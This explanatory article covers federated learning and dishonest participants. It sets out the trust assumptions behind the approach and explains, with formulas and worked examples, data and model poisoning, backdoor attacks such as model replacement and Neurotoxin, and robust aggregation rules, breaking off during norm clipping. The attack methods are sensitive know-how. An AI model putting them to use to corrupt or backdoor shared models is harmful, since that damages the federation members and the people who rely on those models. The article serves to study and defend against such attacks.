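# Federated learning and dishonest participants: poisoning, free-riding, strategic reporting and trust in open agent ecosystems

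## How does federated learning work, and what does it take on trust?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many different owners. Each owner trains the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change. A central server combines the changes and sends out the improved model for another round. The term comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Phones hold photographs and typed messages that are useful for training but often too private to collect. The data owners are the participants (many papers write "clients" or "workers"), and the change each one sends in a round is its update.

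Organisations use federated learning mainly because they cannot, or would rather not, put the data in one place. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) gives the privacy reason, which is that raw data remain at their source. In medicine the obstacles also include cost and regulation. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) points out that there may be many patients in total, but their records are spread across many separate health systems and cannot easily be combined.

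### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a typical round into five steps. The server picks some of the eligible participants; a phone may be eligible only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends each of them the current model and a training program. Each participant runs the program on its own data and returns an update. The server then combines the updates using an aggregation rule, a function that turns many updates into one, and sometimes leaves out devices that take too long. Finally, the server applies the combined update to the shared model before the next round begins.

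In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report that training one Japanese language model for Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. About 8.5 million different phones contributed, out of 35.5 million that were available at some point.

The arithmetic is short. A model is a list of numbers, its weights, written $w$. Participant $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total over all $K$ participants. Let $F_k(w)$ be the model's average error on participant $k$'s examples. The goal is the $w$ that minimises

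$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w),$$

which is just the average error over everybody's examples, regrouped by owner.

The simplest version is FedSGD, short for federated stochastic gradient descent. Each participant computes one gradient, $g_k=\nabla F_k(w_t)$, the direction in which its own error rises fastest from the current model $w_t$. The server averages the gradients, weighting each by its owner's share of the data, and moves the model the opposite way by a step size $\eta$:

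$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,g_k.$$

The result is the same if each participant takes the step itself, $w_{t+1}^k=w_t-\eta g_k$, and the server averages the resulting models. Once the rule has that form, there is no reason for a participant to stop after one step. In FedAvg (federated averaging) each participant works through its data $E$ times in batches of $B$ examples, which comes to $E\,n_k/B$ local steps, and only then returns its model. The server computes

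$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k.$$

The extra local work reduces communication, which is scarce on a phone. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than with synchronised gradient descent. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, reports that FedAvg is still the most used aggregation rule.

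Suppose three hospitals want to train a model that is a single number, a prediction of how many days a patient will stay. If the loss is half the squared error, each hospital's gradient is the current prediction minus its own average stay. Training starts at $w=0$ with $\eta=0.5$.

| Hospital | Records | Average stay | Weight | Gradient at start | Model after one step (FedSGD) | Model after two steps (FedAvg) |
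|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 days | 0.1 | −2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 300 | 4 days | 0.3 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 600 | 6 days | 0.6 | −6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Weighted average | | 5 days | | −5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |

After one round, FedSGD predicts 2.5 days and FedAvg predicts 3.75. Further rounds bring both to 5, the mean of all thousand records, without any hospital sharing a record.

It is less obvious that averaging should work for neural networks. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 examples. The average of the two was a bad model when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg meets this condition by giving everyone the same starting model in every round, although in general the average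 could still be arbitrarily bad.

### Phones and organisations

In a cross-device federation, the participants are consumer devices, typically between about a million and ten billion of them. The server samples a small fraction for each round, keeps no identifier for any device, and may never sample the same one twice. In a cross-silo federation, the participants are organisations such as hospitals or banks, usually no more than a hundred of them according to Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. Most take part in every round, under a known name. If all participants count equally, one phone has 1/6,500 of the influence in a Gboard round, while one bank in a federation of five has a fifth. Avent and colleagues note that an attacker who controls one participant may be insignificant in the cross-device case but could have an enormous impact in the cross-silo case.

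Gboard is the best documented deployment. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, state that every Gboard language model in production that learns from user data is trained by federated learning with differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one user. Google has since changed the system, as Daly and colleagues describe. Phones no longer compute updates. They encrypt their training examples and upload them once, and all the training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, hardware that keeps its memory confidential and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An English model trained this way took three weeks to train, compared with two months for its predecessor, used a third of the privacy budget and performed about as well for people typing.

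This would not count as federated learning under the 2019 definition from Avent and colleagues, which requires that raw data never leave the participant. Google researchers had already loosened the definition in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), which emphasizes the participant's control over the data. The effect on honesty matters more here than the label. Participants whose phones compute no update cannot forge one, but they could still feed their phones invented text.

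The cross-silo examples from 2026 are at an earlier stage. Canada is backing 14 projects with 55 partners that will use federated health data, according to ICT&health's *Canada builds national health data network for AI*, a news report from September. In *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, the country's Digital Health and Discovery Platform describes a system it is still developing and testing with its partners. In finance, engineers from NVIDIA worked with staff of J.P. Morgan, BNY and the Royal Bank of Canada on a proof of concept for detecting fraudulent payments. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated five banks with 200,000 synthetic transactions each. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed frauds and false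 alarms. Banks training alone averaged 0.643, FedAvg reached 0.903, and a model trained on the pooled data reached 0.925.

Most of that gain came from differences between the banks. Each one had seen only some types of fraud, and after federated training banks scored above 0.94 on types absent from their own records. Differences between the data distributions of honest participants go by the name of heterogeneity (the literature also writes "non-IID data", for data that are not independent and identically distributed). Avent and colleagues distinguish several forms:

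- The inputs differ: people write the same word with a different slant.
- The labels differ in frequency: photographs of kangaroos come from Australia and from zoos.
- The same label looks different: a parked car in winter has snow on it in some places only.
- The same input deserves a different label: two people who type the same words want a different next word.
- The amounts differ: some participants hold far more data than others.

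Heterogeneity is thus a large part of the reason to join a federation, but it also makes the federation hard to police. A server that cannot look at the data has trouble telling an honest participant with unusual records from a dishonest one. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this heterogeneity.

### What nobody checks

McMahan and colleagues wrote that their design still requires "some trust of the server", and they left participants that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. Ten years later, Roth and colleagues list two limitations of their own work: they assumed honest behaviour throughout and did not test malicious updates. Assuming honest behaviour here involves at least six separate assumptions.

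The first two assumptions are that the data are real and that the participant did the computation. The server receives a long list of numbers. It will include any list of the right length in the average, whether the list came from a week of genuine typing, made-up records or a random number generator.

The server also has to trust each participant's count of its own records, which determines the weight $n_k/n$, because the server never sees the records. If hospital A in the example claims 9,100 records instead of 100, without altering its gradients, its weight rises from 10% to 91% and training settles on a stay of 2.3 days instead of 5.

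A server could ignore reported counts and give every participant equal weight. It would then depend more on a fourth assumption, that each participant is a separate party, because someone who signed up ten times would get ten times the weight. In a cross-silo federation, contracts and known identities make repeat sign-ups difficult. Cross-device systems offer much less protection, partly by design. McMahan and colleagues recommend sending updates without identifying information, perhaps over the anonymity network Tor, because the server can average them without knowing where they came from.

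The fifth assumption is that all participants want the same model. The objective $f(w)$ is an average over all participants, but an individual participant may not care about that average. Hospital A's patients stay 2 days, so a model that predicts 5 serves it badly, and the inflated count described above would move the prediction towards 2. Participants may also be commercial rivals. Avent and colleagues mention companies that fear their data will help a competitor who contributes less and receives the same result.

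Finally, the participants trust the server to compute the average it promised, to send everyone the same model and to leave individual updates alone. Xu and Zhang describe the Gboard system of 2025 as having a "trusted server". In the standard design, the party running the server also chooses who takes part, what they train and what model comes out.

### Four models of behaviour

Researchers must specify what a dishonest party might do before they can analyze these risks precisely. An *honest* party follows the protocol, uses true data and looks only at what it needs to see.

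An *honest-but-curious* (or "semi-honest") party also follows the protocol, but studies every message it receives for private information, which the messages often contain. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with one weight per word, where the non-zero entries of a user's gradient show exactly which words that user typed. This kind of curiosity doesn't damage the model, but it is the reason for secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates.

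A *strategic* party follows the protocol unless departing from it serves its own interest. Hospital A with its inflated count is strategic, and so is a company that saves computing costs by returning last round's model with a little noise added. The table of threats in Avent and colleagues lists curious and malicious parties but not strategic ones. They discuss strategic behavior elsewhere, as a problem of incentives between business competitors. Much of the field is divided in the same way, with security researchers studying what an attacker could do and economists studying what a member would want to do.

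A *Byzantine* party may send anything at all, and the analysis supposes that it picks whatever does the most harm. In the example hospital A, with its true weight of a tenth, could return −24 in the first round of FedSGD and set the average to zero. The word comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, a paper about computers that fail by giving conflicting information to different parts of a system. It pictures generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". (In the first draft the generals were Albanian. Lamport later recalled changing the name after Jack Goldberg observed that there were Albanians outside Albania, who might take offence.)

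The paper's best-known result is that, when a traitor can alter messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. That bound does not apply to a federation with an honest server. A traitor can prevent agreement by telling one general to attack and another to retreat, but an honest server sends every participant the same model, so they don't have to reach agreement among themselves. A dishonest server can send conflicting messages, as a traitor does. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) considers a server that sends different models to different participants to infer their data from how they respond.

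The generals' other requirement does carry over: a small number of traitors must not lead the loyal generals into a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues did not try to define a bad plan, but suggested a robust method such as a majority vote. They argued that traitors could swing the vote only when the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This is less reassuring for federated learning, because honest participants with heterogeneous data disagree all the time, in millions of dimensions, and a false update can go unnoticed among their differences.

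The common kinds of misconduct line up with the assumptions as follows.

| Misconduct | Assumption it breaks | Typical model of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: training on corrupted records | The data are real | Byzantine or strategic |
| Model poisoning: replacing the computed update with another | The participant did the computation | Byzantine or strategic |
| Free-riding: taking the model while contributing little or nothing | The participant did the computation, on its full data | Strategic |
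| Overstating the number of records | The dataset size is true | Strategic or Byzantine |
| Sybil attack: one party posing as many | Each participant is one party | Byzantine or strategic |
| Shading an update towards one's own needs | All participants want the same model | Strategic |
| Altering the average, or sending out different models | The server behaves | Byzantine server |
| Reading private data out of the messages | None about the model's accuracy; it breaks confidentiality | Honest but curious |

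The Byzantine model lets a bad participant do anything, including whatever a strategic participant would do, but it usually assumes that at most a certain fraction of participants are bad and the rest are honest. Strategic analysis lets every participant deviate, but only when they gain from it. A rule that withstands 20 saboteurs among 100 companies is therefore not guaranteed to work if all 100 distort their updates slightly. Nor will a payment that makes honesty profitable stop a saboteur who has no interest in the money.

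## How can a participant damage or steer the shared model?

If a server averages the updates it receives, any single participant who knows what the others have sent can make that average whatever they choose. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) gave a one-line algebraic proof of this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*.

Suppose ten participants each send one number, and the server takes the plain average. Nine honest participants send 1. The tenth wants the average to be −1, so the ten numbers must add up to −10. The honest numbers add up to 9, so the tenth participant sends −19. If it wanted an average of 1,000 instead, it would send 9,991.

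The general case is no harder. Let the server compute $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, where $V_i$ is participant $i$'s update and the $\lambda_i$ are any non-zero weights. Participant $n$ wants the result to be $U$, and sends

$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}V_i .$$

Everything except $U$ cancels, so one participant sets every entry of the combined update, even when there are millions. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a participant with a small weight can send a larger update. Only a weight of zero would stop the attack, and the server doesn't know which participant to give it to.

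Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker sees everybody's updates, but a participant can work out much of that information from the shared model. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, point out that the change in the model from one round to the next reveals the sum of all the updates. A participant can subtract its own update to get everyone else's total. If our tenth participant sent an honest 1 last round and the average was 1, the others must have sent 9 between them. As long as honest updates change slowly, sending −19 in the next round will still bring the average to about −1.

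A server that checked the numbers would detect a −19 among nine 1s. Much of the later work on attacks is about getting some of the same effect without standing out.

### Where an attack enters, and what it is for

In data poisoning, the attacker alters its training records but runs the server's program as instructed, so it can only send updates that some set of records would produce. In model poisoning, the attacker forges the update directly, so that limit doesn't apply.

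Attacks also differ in their goals. Untargeted attacks raise the model's error on all inputs, while targeted attacks aim for particular mistakes, such as reading one class of image as another. A backdoor is a targeted attack that leaves the model behaving normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as stop signs with a certain sticker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) sort 15 attacks along these lines in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"). Most model poisoning in their collection is untargeted, and most data poisoning is targeted. Many backdoor attacks combine data and model poisoning by training on poisoned data and then altering the update.

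Researchers disagree about whether untargeted damage is the more worrying aim. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, call it "not very interesting", because the attacker gains no later benefit and the server will see the accuracy fall and react. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, consider it the more severe threat, because it can cripple the whole model. The answer depends on who is attacking. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, imagine a company that wants a competitor's system to fail. Such a company would not mind if the failure were visible. An attacker who wants to exploit the finished model needs it to go into use, so the model must appear to work well.

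### Ruining the model for everyone

Label flipping is the simplest form of data poisoning. With $L$ classes numbered from 0, the attacker relabels class $l$ as $L-l-1$, so with ten digits every 0 becomes a 9 and every 1 becomes an 8. The attacker then trains as instructed, so the update is a real gradient computed on wrong data, which limits the damage it can do. Fang and colleagues flipped the labels on 20 of 100 devices and found that the error often barely changed when the server used robust aggregation, a rule designed to limit the influence of false updates.

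In a sign-flipping attack, the attacker computes its honest update $g$ but sends $-\lambda g$. In the example with ten participants, a plain flip ($\lambda=1$) only lowers the average from 1 to 0.8. The attacker needs $\lambda=9$ to bring the average to 0, which stops training, and $\lambda=19$ to bring it to −1. Serious damage therefore requires an update large enough to be conspicuous. Sending random noise has the same drawback.

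Baruch and colleagues showed that an attacker can do a lot of harm by making small changes to many weights at once, always in a consistent direction. Their attack exploits the variation among honest updates.

Suppose an attacker controls 24 of 50 participants, and the server uses the median (the middle value) for each weight. A majority is 26, so if the 24 all send the same value and two honest participants happen to lie further out on the same side, the attacker's value becomes the median. The attacker therefore needs to know how far out it can go and still have two honest participants beyond it. Baruch and colleagues treat the honest values as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, look up the point that leaves 2 of 50 beyond it, and get $\mu+1.75\sigma$. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that counts only the 26 honest participants, which reduces the shift to about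 $1.43\sigma$. Their count is better because only honest participants can lie beyond the attacker's value, and at $1.75\sigma$ about one of the 26 would be expected there, not two.

A shift of that size can reverse the model's update, even though honest participants often deviate by as much, because honest deviations point in different directions and mostly cancel out. Suppose the honest values average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. Shifting the median down by 1.43 gives −1.23, so the model moves in the wrong direction, and faster than it would have moved in the right one. According to the abstract of the published version of *A Little Is Enough*, the attack requires the variance between participants' gradients to be high enough.

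**Inner product manipulation.** Many robust aggregation rules are proven to keep the combined update within some distance of the true average. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) argues that distance is the wrong thing to guarantee. Gradient descent makes progress only if the combined update points roughly the same way as the true gradient, so that their inner product (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is not negative. Towards the end of training, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, so the combined update can lie close to it and still point the opposite way.

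In a toy example, three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, which makes the median of all five values −0.1. This is only 0.2 from the honest mean but has the opposite sign, so training moves the model in the wrong direction.

Attackers can use large negative values against the median because it depends on how many such values there are, not on their size. Against Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues that adopts the one update closest to its neighbours, the attackers instead all send the honest mean multiplied by a small negative number. Their updates are identical, so each has close neighbours. The theorems assume a hard case, though, in which the attackers see every honest gradient and make up almost half of the participants.

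**Optimised updates.** Fang and colleagues turned the search for a harmful update into an optimisation problem, which the attacker solves afresh in each round. Let $s_j$ be +1 if weight $j$ of the shared model would rise this round without an attack, and −1 if it would fall. Let $w$ be the model that would result without the attack and $w'$ the model that results with it. The attacker picks its updates to maximise

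$$s^{\top}(w-w'),$$

which measures how far the model moves against its natural direction, added up over all weights.

How attackers choose their false updates depends on the aggregation rule. A trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. If a weight was about to fall, the attackers send values just above the largest honest one, and if it was about to rise, they send values just below the smallest. The server then discards false values at one end and honest values at the other, which shifts the average of the rest. Krum selects a model that lies close to others, so the attackers place one false model some distance $\lambda$ in the wrong direction, surround it with near-copies, and keep halving $\lambda$ until Krum would select it. Attackers who don't know the rule can guess one. Fang and colleagues found that updates built for one rule also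 harm others, to varying degrees.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, provide an attack that needs no particular rule. Min-Max starts at the mean of the honest updates and moves in a harmful direction for as long as one condition holds: the false update must be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. (A variant, Min-Sum, does the same with the sum of squared distances.)

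Checks on distance have trouble catching false updates in high dimensions. Suppose the model has 10,000 weights, and in each of them the honest updates scatter independently around their mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. A typical honest update is then $\sigma\sqrt{10{,}000}=100\sigma$ from the mean, and two honest updates are about $141\sigma$ apart. A false update that lies $100\sigma$ from the mean in one fixed direction is also about $141\sigma$ from each honest one, so its distance doesn't set it apart. If the mean honest update is $0.1\sigma$ in each weight, it is only $10\sigma$ long, and an attacker can send −9 times that mean while staying $100\sigma$ from it. If 20 of 100 participants do so, the plain average is $0.8\times 1+0.2\times(-9)=-1$ times the honest mean, which exactly reverses the honest update. Real updates are less regular than those in this example.

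**Mimicry.** An attacker can also copy an honest participant instead of sending false values. For example, suppose three hospitals of equal weight have patients who stay 2, 4 and 6 days on average, so the mean and the median are both 4. If two attackers join and repeat whatever the first hospital sends, the mean falls to 3.2 and the median to 2. Checking the updates for signs of forgery doesn't help, because an honest hospital would send every one of these values. The damage comes entirely from heterogeneity, since copying one hospital would change nothing if all three had the same kind of patients.

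### Backdoors

The basic method for planting a backdoor comes from ordinary machine learning. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, to some training images and changes their labels to the class it wants. A model trained on the mixture learns its normal task and also learns to associate the trigger with that class. This is harder in a federation because the server averages the attacker's update with many others that lack the association.

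Model replacement overcomes the averaging by scale. Write the server's step as

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(w^k-w_t\right),$$

where $w^k$ is the model from participant $k$, $K$ is the number of participants and $\eta$ is the server's step size. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ and submits $w_t+\frac{K}{\eta}(X-w_t)$. The factor $K/\eta$ cancels the server's $\eta/K$, and the new shared model is $X$ plus the averaged changes from the honest participants. Late in training those changes are small, so the result is close to $X$. This is the algebra of Blanchard and colleagues again, except that the attacker doesn't bother to subtract what the others send.

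With 100 participants and $\eta=1$ the attacker multiplies its change by 100, which is hardly discreet. It can compensate during training by adding a penalty to its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on the normal and backdoored examples together, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how abnormal the model would look to the server, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Baruch and colleagues describe a 2018 demonstration by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that used a similar penalty to stay close to the original weights. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) also relies on boosting the malicious part of an update, usually from a single participant. Baruch and colleagues do not use boosting. They look for a backdoor among shifts small enough to be hidden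 by the variation among honest updates.

Edge-case attacks create a backdoor without an artificial trigger. They use natural inputs from the far tail of the distribution, which hardly any other participant has in their data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The attacker adds mislabeled digits from ARDIS, a collection taken from historical documents, with noisier images and more varied handwriting. Honest participants have few examples that would correct the error, and testing the model on ordinary digits won't reveal it. The attacker can also limit the size of its update during training so that the update passes a check on its length.

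In a distributed backdoor attack, several attackers can divide one trigger pattern between them. Each trains on a different fragment, so no participant's data contain the whole pattern. The attackers later present the complete pattern to the finished model. They need some coordination beforehand so that the fragments combine into one trigger.

A planted backdoor may not last, because training continues after the attacker leaves and every honest round changes the weights. If the weights that carry the backdoor also matter for the normal task, ordinary updates will overwrite them, even if nobody knows the backdoor is there.

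In stochastic gradient descent, a small number of weights account for most of the length of the honest participants' combined update, and the others barely change. Neurotoxin, an attack designed for durability, avoids the weights that change most. The attacker finds the entries where the shared model's gradient is smallest, changes only those, and caps the size of its update. The backdoor is then stored in weights that honest training rarely changes. An edge-case backdoor may last for a related reason, since rare inputs produce few honest gradients that would counteract it.

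### What the attacker must know

These attacks differ widely in how much the attacker must know. Fang and colleagues consider an attacker with full knowledge of every participant's data and model, mainly to find an upper limit on the damage. Such knowledge is unlikely when data stays on many separate devices. In their partial-knowledge version, the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values from the devices it controls. It then sends values three to four standard deviations from that mean, which it can expect to lie beyond almost all the honest ones.

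| Attack | What the attacker must know about the others |
|---|---|
| Label flipping, sign flipping, random noise | Nothing |
| Small shifts (Baruch and colleagues) | Mean and spread of honest updates, which it estimates from the participants it controls |
| Inner product manipulation | Mean of the honest updates |
| Optimised updates (Fang and colleagues) | All honest models, or estimates from its own participants; preferably also the aggregation rule |
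| Min-Max | Distances between honest updates, or estimates of them |
| Mimicry | One honest update |
| Model replacement | Number of participants and the server's step size, both of which it can estimate |
| Edge-case backdoor | Which inputs are rare in the others' data |
| Distributed backdoor | Nothing about honest participants, but the attackers must share a plan |
| Neurotoxin | Which weights honest training leaves alone, which it can judge from the shared model |

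Most of the subtler attacks in the table also need several attackers working together. They pool their data to estimate how much honest updates vary, then submit identical or nearly identical updates. Mouri and colleagues doubt that this is practical on a large scale. Experiments commonly assume that about 20% of participants are malicious. In a federation of a million devices, that means 200,000 attackers, who would have to exchange messages in every round without being noticed. An attacker can instead use fake participants. Mouri and colleagues say these can be run cheaply in emulators, as *PoisonedFL* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) proposes, although a server that verifies its participants may catch them.

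XFED is a non-collusive attack, which Mouri and colleagues define as one in which no compromised participant shares information with another, or with any outside controller, while generating its update. Each compromised participant uses only its own data, its own training code and the shared models it has received, and doesn't know the aggregation rule.

In each round, the compromised participant first computes an honest update $\varphi^b$. It then picks a harmful direction $\psi$, in the stronger variant simply the reverse of its own update scaled to length one, and sends

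$$\varphi^m=\varphi^b+\mu\psi,\qquad \psi=-\frac{\varphi^b}{\lVert\varphi^b\rVert}.$$

The result lies on the same line as the honest update, but is either shortened or, if $\mu$ is greater than the honest update's length, reversed. The attack is therefore close to plain sign flipping, and its contribution is the way it chooses $\mu$. Min-Max would set $\mu$ based on the distances between honest updates, but a lone participant can't see those updates.

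XFED uses the history of the shared model instead. Mouri and colleagues reason that once training has stabilized, the distance between two honest models is comparable to how far the shared model moves in a round. The participant therefore records each change in the shared model. For every weight, it computes the median of those changes and their median absolute deviation (the typical distance from that median, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds can't distort). It then adds $\lambda$ times the deviation to the median, with $\lambda=4$ in the main experiments. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$.

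Earlier attacks also used the shared model's history. Farhadkhani and colleagues used its latest change, and *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) estimates an honest reference model from its earlier versions. XFED shows that this history is enough to mount an attack even if the attackers never communicate with each other. With 20% of participants compromised, it did substantial damage under most of the defences Mouri and colleagues tested. The main exception was FLTrust, where the server checks updates against a small trusted dataset of its own.

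The compromised participants don't communicate during training, but they all run the same malicious program, so they were coordinated in advance. Somebody still has to infect those 200,000 devices. Estimating $\mu$ also requires a series of past models. A bank that takes part in every round will have one, but a phone that the server samples once will not, unless the server sends every model to everyone, as Mouri and colleagues assume.

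### When false records can do the work of a false update

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under certain conditions, attacks on the data are as powerful as attacks on the update, even though an attacker who controls the update can send anything and change it in every round.

In the hospital example from the previous section, each hospital's gradient was the predicted stay minus its own average stay. Suppose the prediction is 5 days and nine hospitals each average 4 days, so each sends 1. The tenth wants to send −19. It could forge that number, or it could invent records with an average stay of 24 days and run the program unaltered on them, because $5-24=-19$.

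The match is exact for only one round, because the gradient from the invented records changes as the prediction rises. But training with those records still converges to $(9\times4+24)/10=6$ days instead of 4. A participant who cares only about the final model can therefore shift it with invented records alone.

The theorem concerns personalised federated learning, where each participant keeps a model of its own and a penalty ties it to the shared one. It states that a participant can drive the shared model to a given target with false gradients if and only if some dataset brings the model as close to that target as one likes. There are four main conditions:

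- The loss is convex: it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- The server's step size is constant.
- The false gradients settle down to a limit.
- The system has a property that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning. Any participant who provides enough honest data will eventually get the model it prefers, whatever the others provide.

The last condition makes the attack possible, even though it sounds desirable. The proof replaces the stream of false gradients with a single false local model that produces the same limit. The attacker then makes up a large dataset and labels it with that model's predictions. Because the system learns faithfully from anyone with enough data, it learns the false model.

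An attacker can manipulate a linear regression model with one crafted record, but its values have to grow with the number of participants, and a simple outlier check would flag it. The attacker can instead use many records with ordinary values, though the number needed grows with the square of the number of participants. Farhadkhani and colleagues needed 2,000 crafted images against 60,000 honest ones to manipulate a linear classifier of handwritten digits.

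Linear and logistic regression meet the theorem's conditions, but deep neural networks generally don't, because their losses are not convex and no single set of weights is best for a participant, since neurons can be swapped without changing what the network computes. The theorem covers at most the last layer, with all the others fixed.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested whole networks instead. They took a malicious gradient and searched for images whose correctly computed gradient would resemble it. This is harder than forging the gradient, because a small colour image in their experiments has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than the network has weights. Data poisoning was less effective overall than forging gradients, but it could still reduce a network to random guessing, in the most extreme case with 1%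 of the data poisoned. However, their attacker knew the current weights and could craft new images at every step, whereas a data poisoner normally has to choose its records before training begins.

That difference in timing can matter more for performance on new data than for training error. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) compared the best error that any gradient-based method can guarantee on the honest participants' training objective. For a class of well-behaved losses and bounded heterogeneity, this error is of the same order under data poisoning and arbitrary updates. It grows with the fraction of bad participants and with how much the honest ones differ. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) measured how much the trained model can change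 when one honest record changes, since a model that depends heavily on single records tends to do worse on new data. With $f$ bad participants out of $n$, data poisoning adds a term of order $f/(n-f)$ to that sensitivity. Arbitrary updates add at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$, which is larger and grows without limit as $f$ approaches half of $n$. They proved this lower bound only for one leading robust rule, and only when at least a third of the participants are bad.

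In their proof, the attackers watch the messages from honest participants and change their behaviour when a single record changes. An attacker that trains on a fixed set of invented records can't adapt this way. But, as Farhadkhani and colleagues stressed in 2022, it can hand over its entire dataset and prove that it carried out every computation correctly. In content moderation or language, where people honestly disagree about the right label, it can even claim that the records are sincere.

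## Can the server filter out false updates?

A server can limit the damage from false updates, without seeing the data behind them, by replacing the weighted average with a robust aggregation rule. Most of these rules need an honest majority, and they work best when honest participants hold similar data.

The $n$ participants send updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and $f$ of the participants are Byzantine. The server doesn't know which ones, and usually doesn't know $f$ either.

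### Comparing the updates with each other

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight of the model separately:

$$[F]_j=\operatorname{median}\big([x_1]_j,\dots,[x_n]_j\big).$$

It requires that fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine, but the server needn't supply a number. For the trimmed mean, the server must choose how many attackers to prepare for, $\hat f$. For each weight it drops the $\hat f$ largest and $\hat f$ smallest values and averages the set $U_j$ of values that remain:

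$$[F]_j=\frac{1}{n-2\hat f}\sum_{x\in U_j}x .$$

Krum compares whole updates instead of single weights. Each update gets a score, its mean squared distance to the $n-f$ updates nearest to it (a set $N_i$ that includes the update itself):

$$s(x_i)=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 .$$

Krum returns the update with the lowest score, and MultiKrum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Some versions count one fewer neighbour when computing the score. Both rules need an estimate of $f$ and more than $2f+2$ participants. Zhang and colleagues list all four rules as designed for participants with equal amounts of data from the same distribution.

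Suppose seven hospitals each report their average patient stay in days. Five honestly report 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, the last from a rehabilitation hospital. The mean of these five reports is 5. The other two hospitals lie, either crudely, by reporting 60 and 90, or discreetly, by each reporting 1.

| Rule | Result with lies of 60 and 90 | Result with lies of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25 | 3.9 |
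| Median | 5 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two at each end | 6.7 | 3 |
| Krum | 5 | 2 |
| MultiKrum, averaging five | 5 | 2.2 |

All four rules work well against the crude lies, but all do worse than the plain average against the discreet ones. Under Krum, the report of 2 has the best (lowest) score, 1.4, because the false reports are so close to it. The two false reports score 2.8 each, the honest report of 5 scores 6, and the rehabilitation hospital's report scores 46. MultiKrum therefore keeps both false reports and discards two honest ones.

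### Limiting how far an update can pull

Norm bounding, also called norm clipping, keeps every update but shrinks any that is longer than a threshold $M$:

$$F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i}{\max(1,\lVert x_i\rVert/M)} .$$

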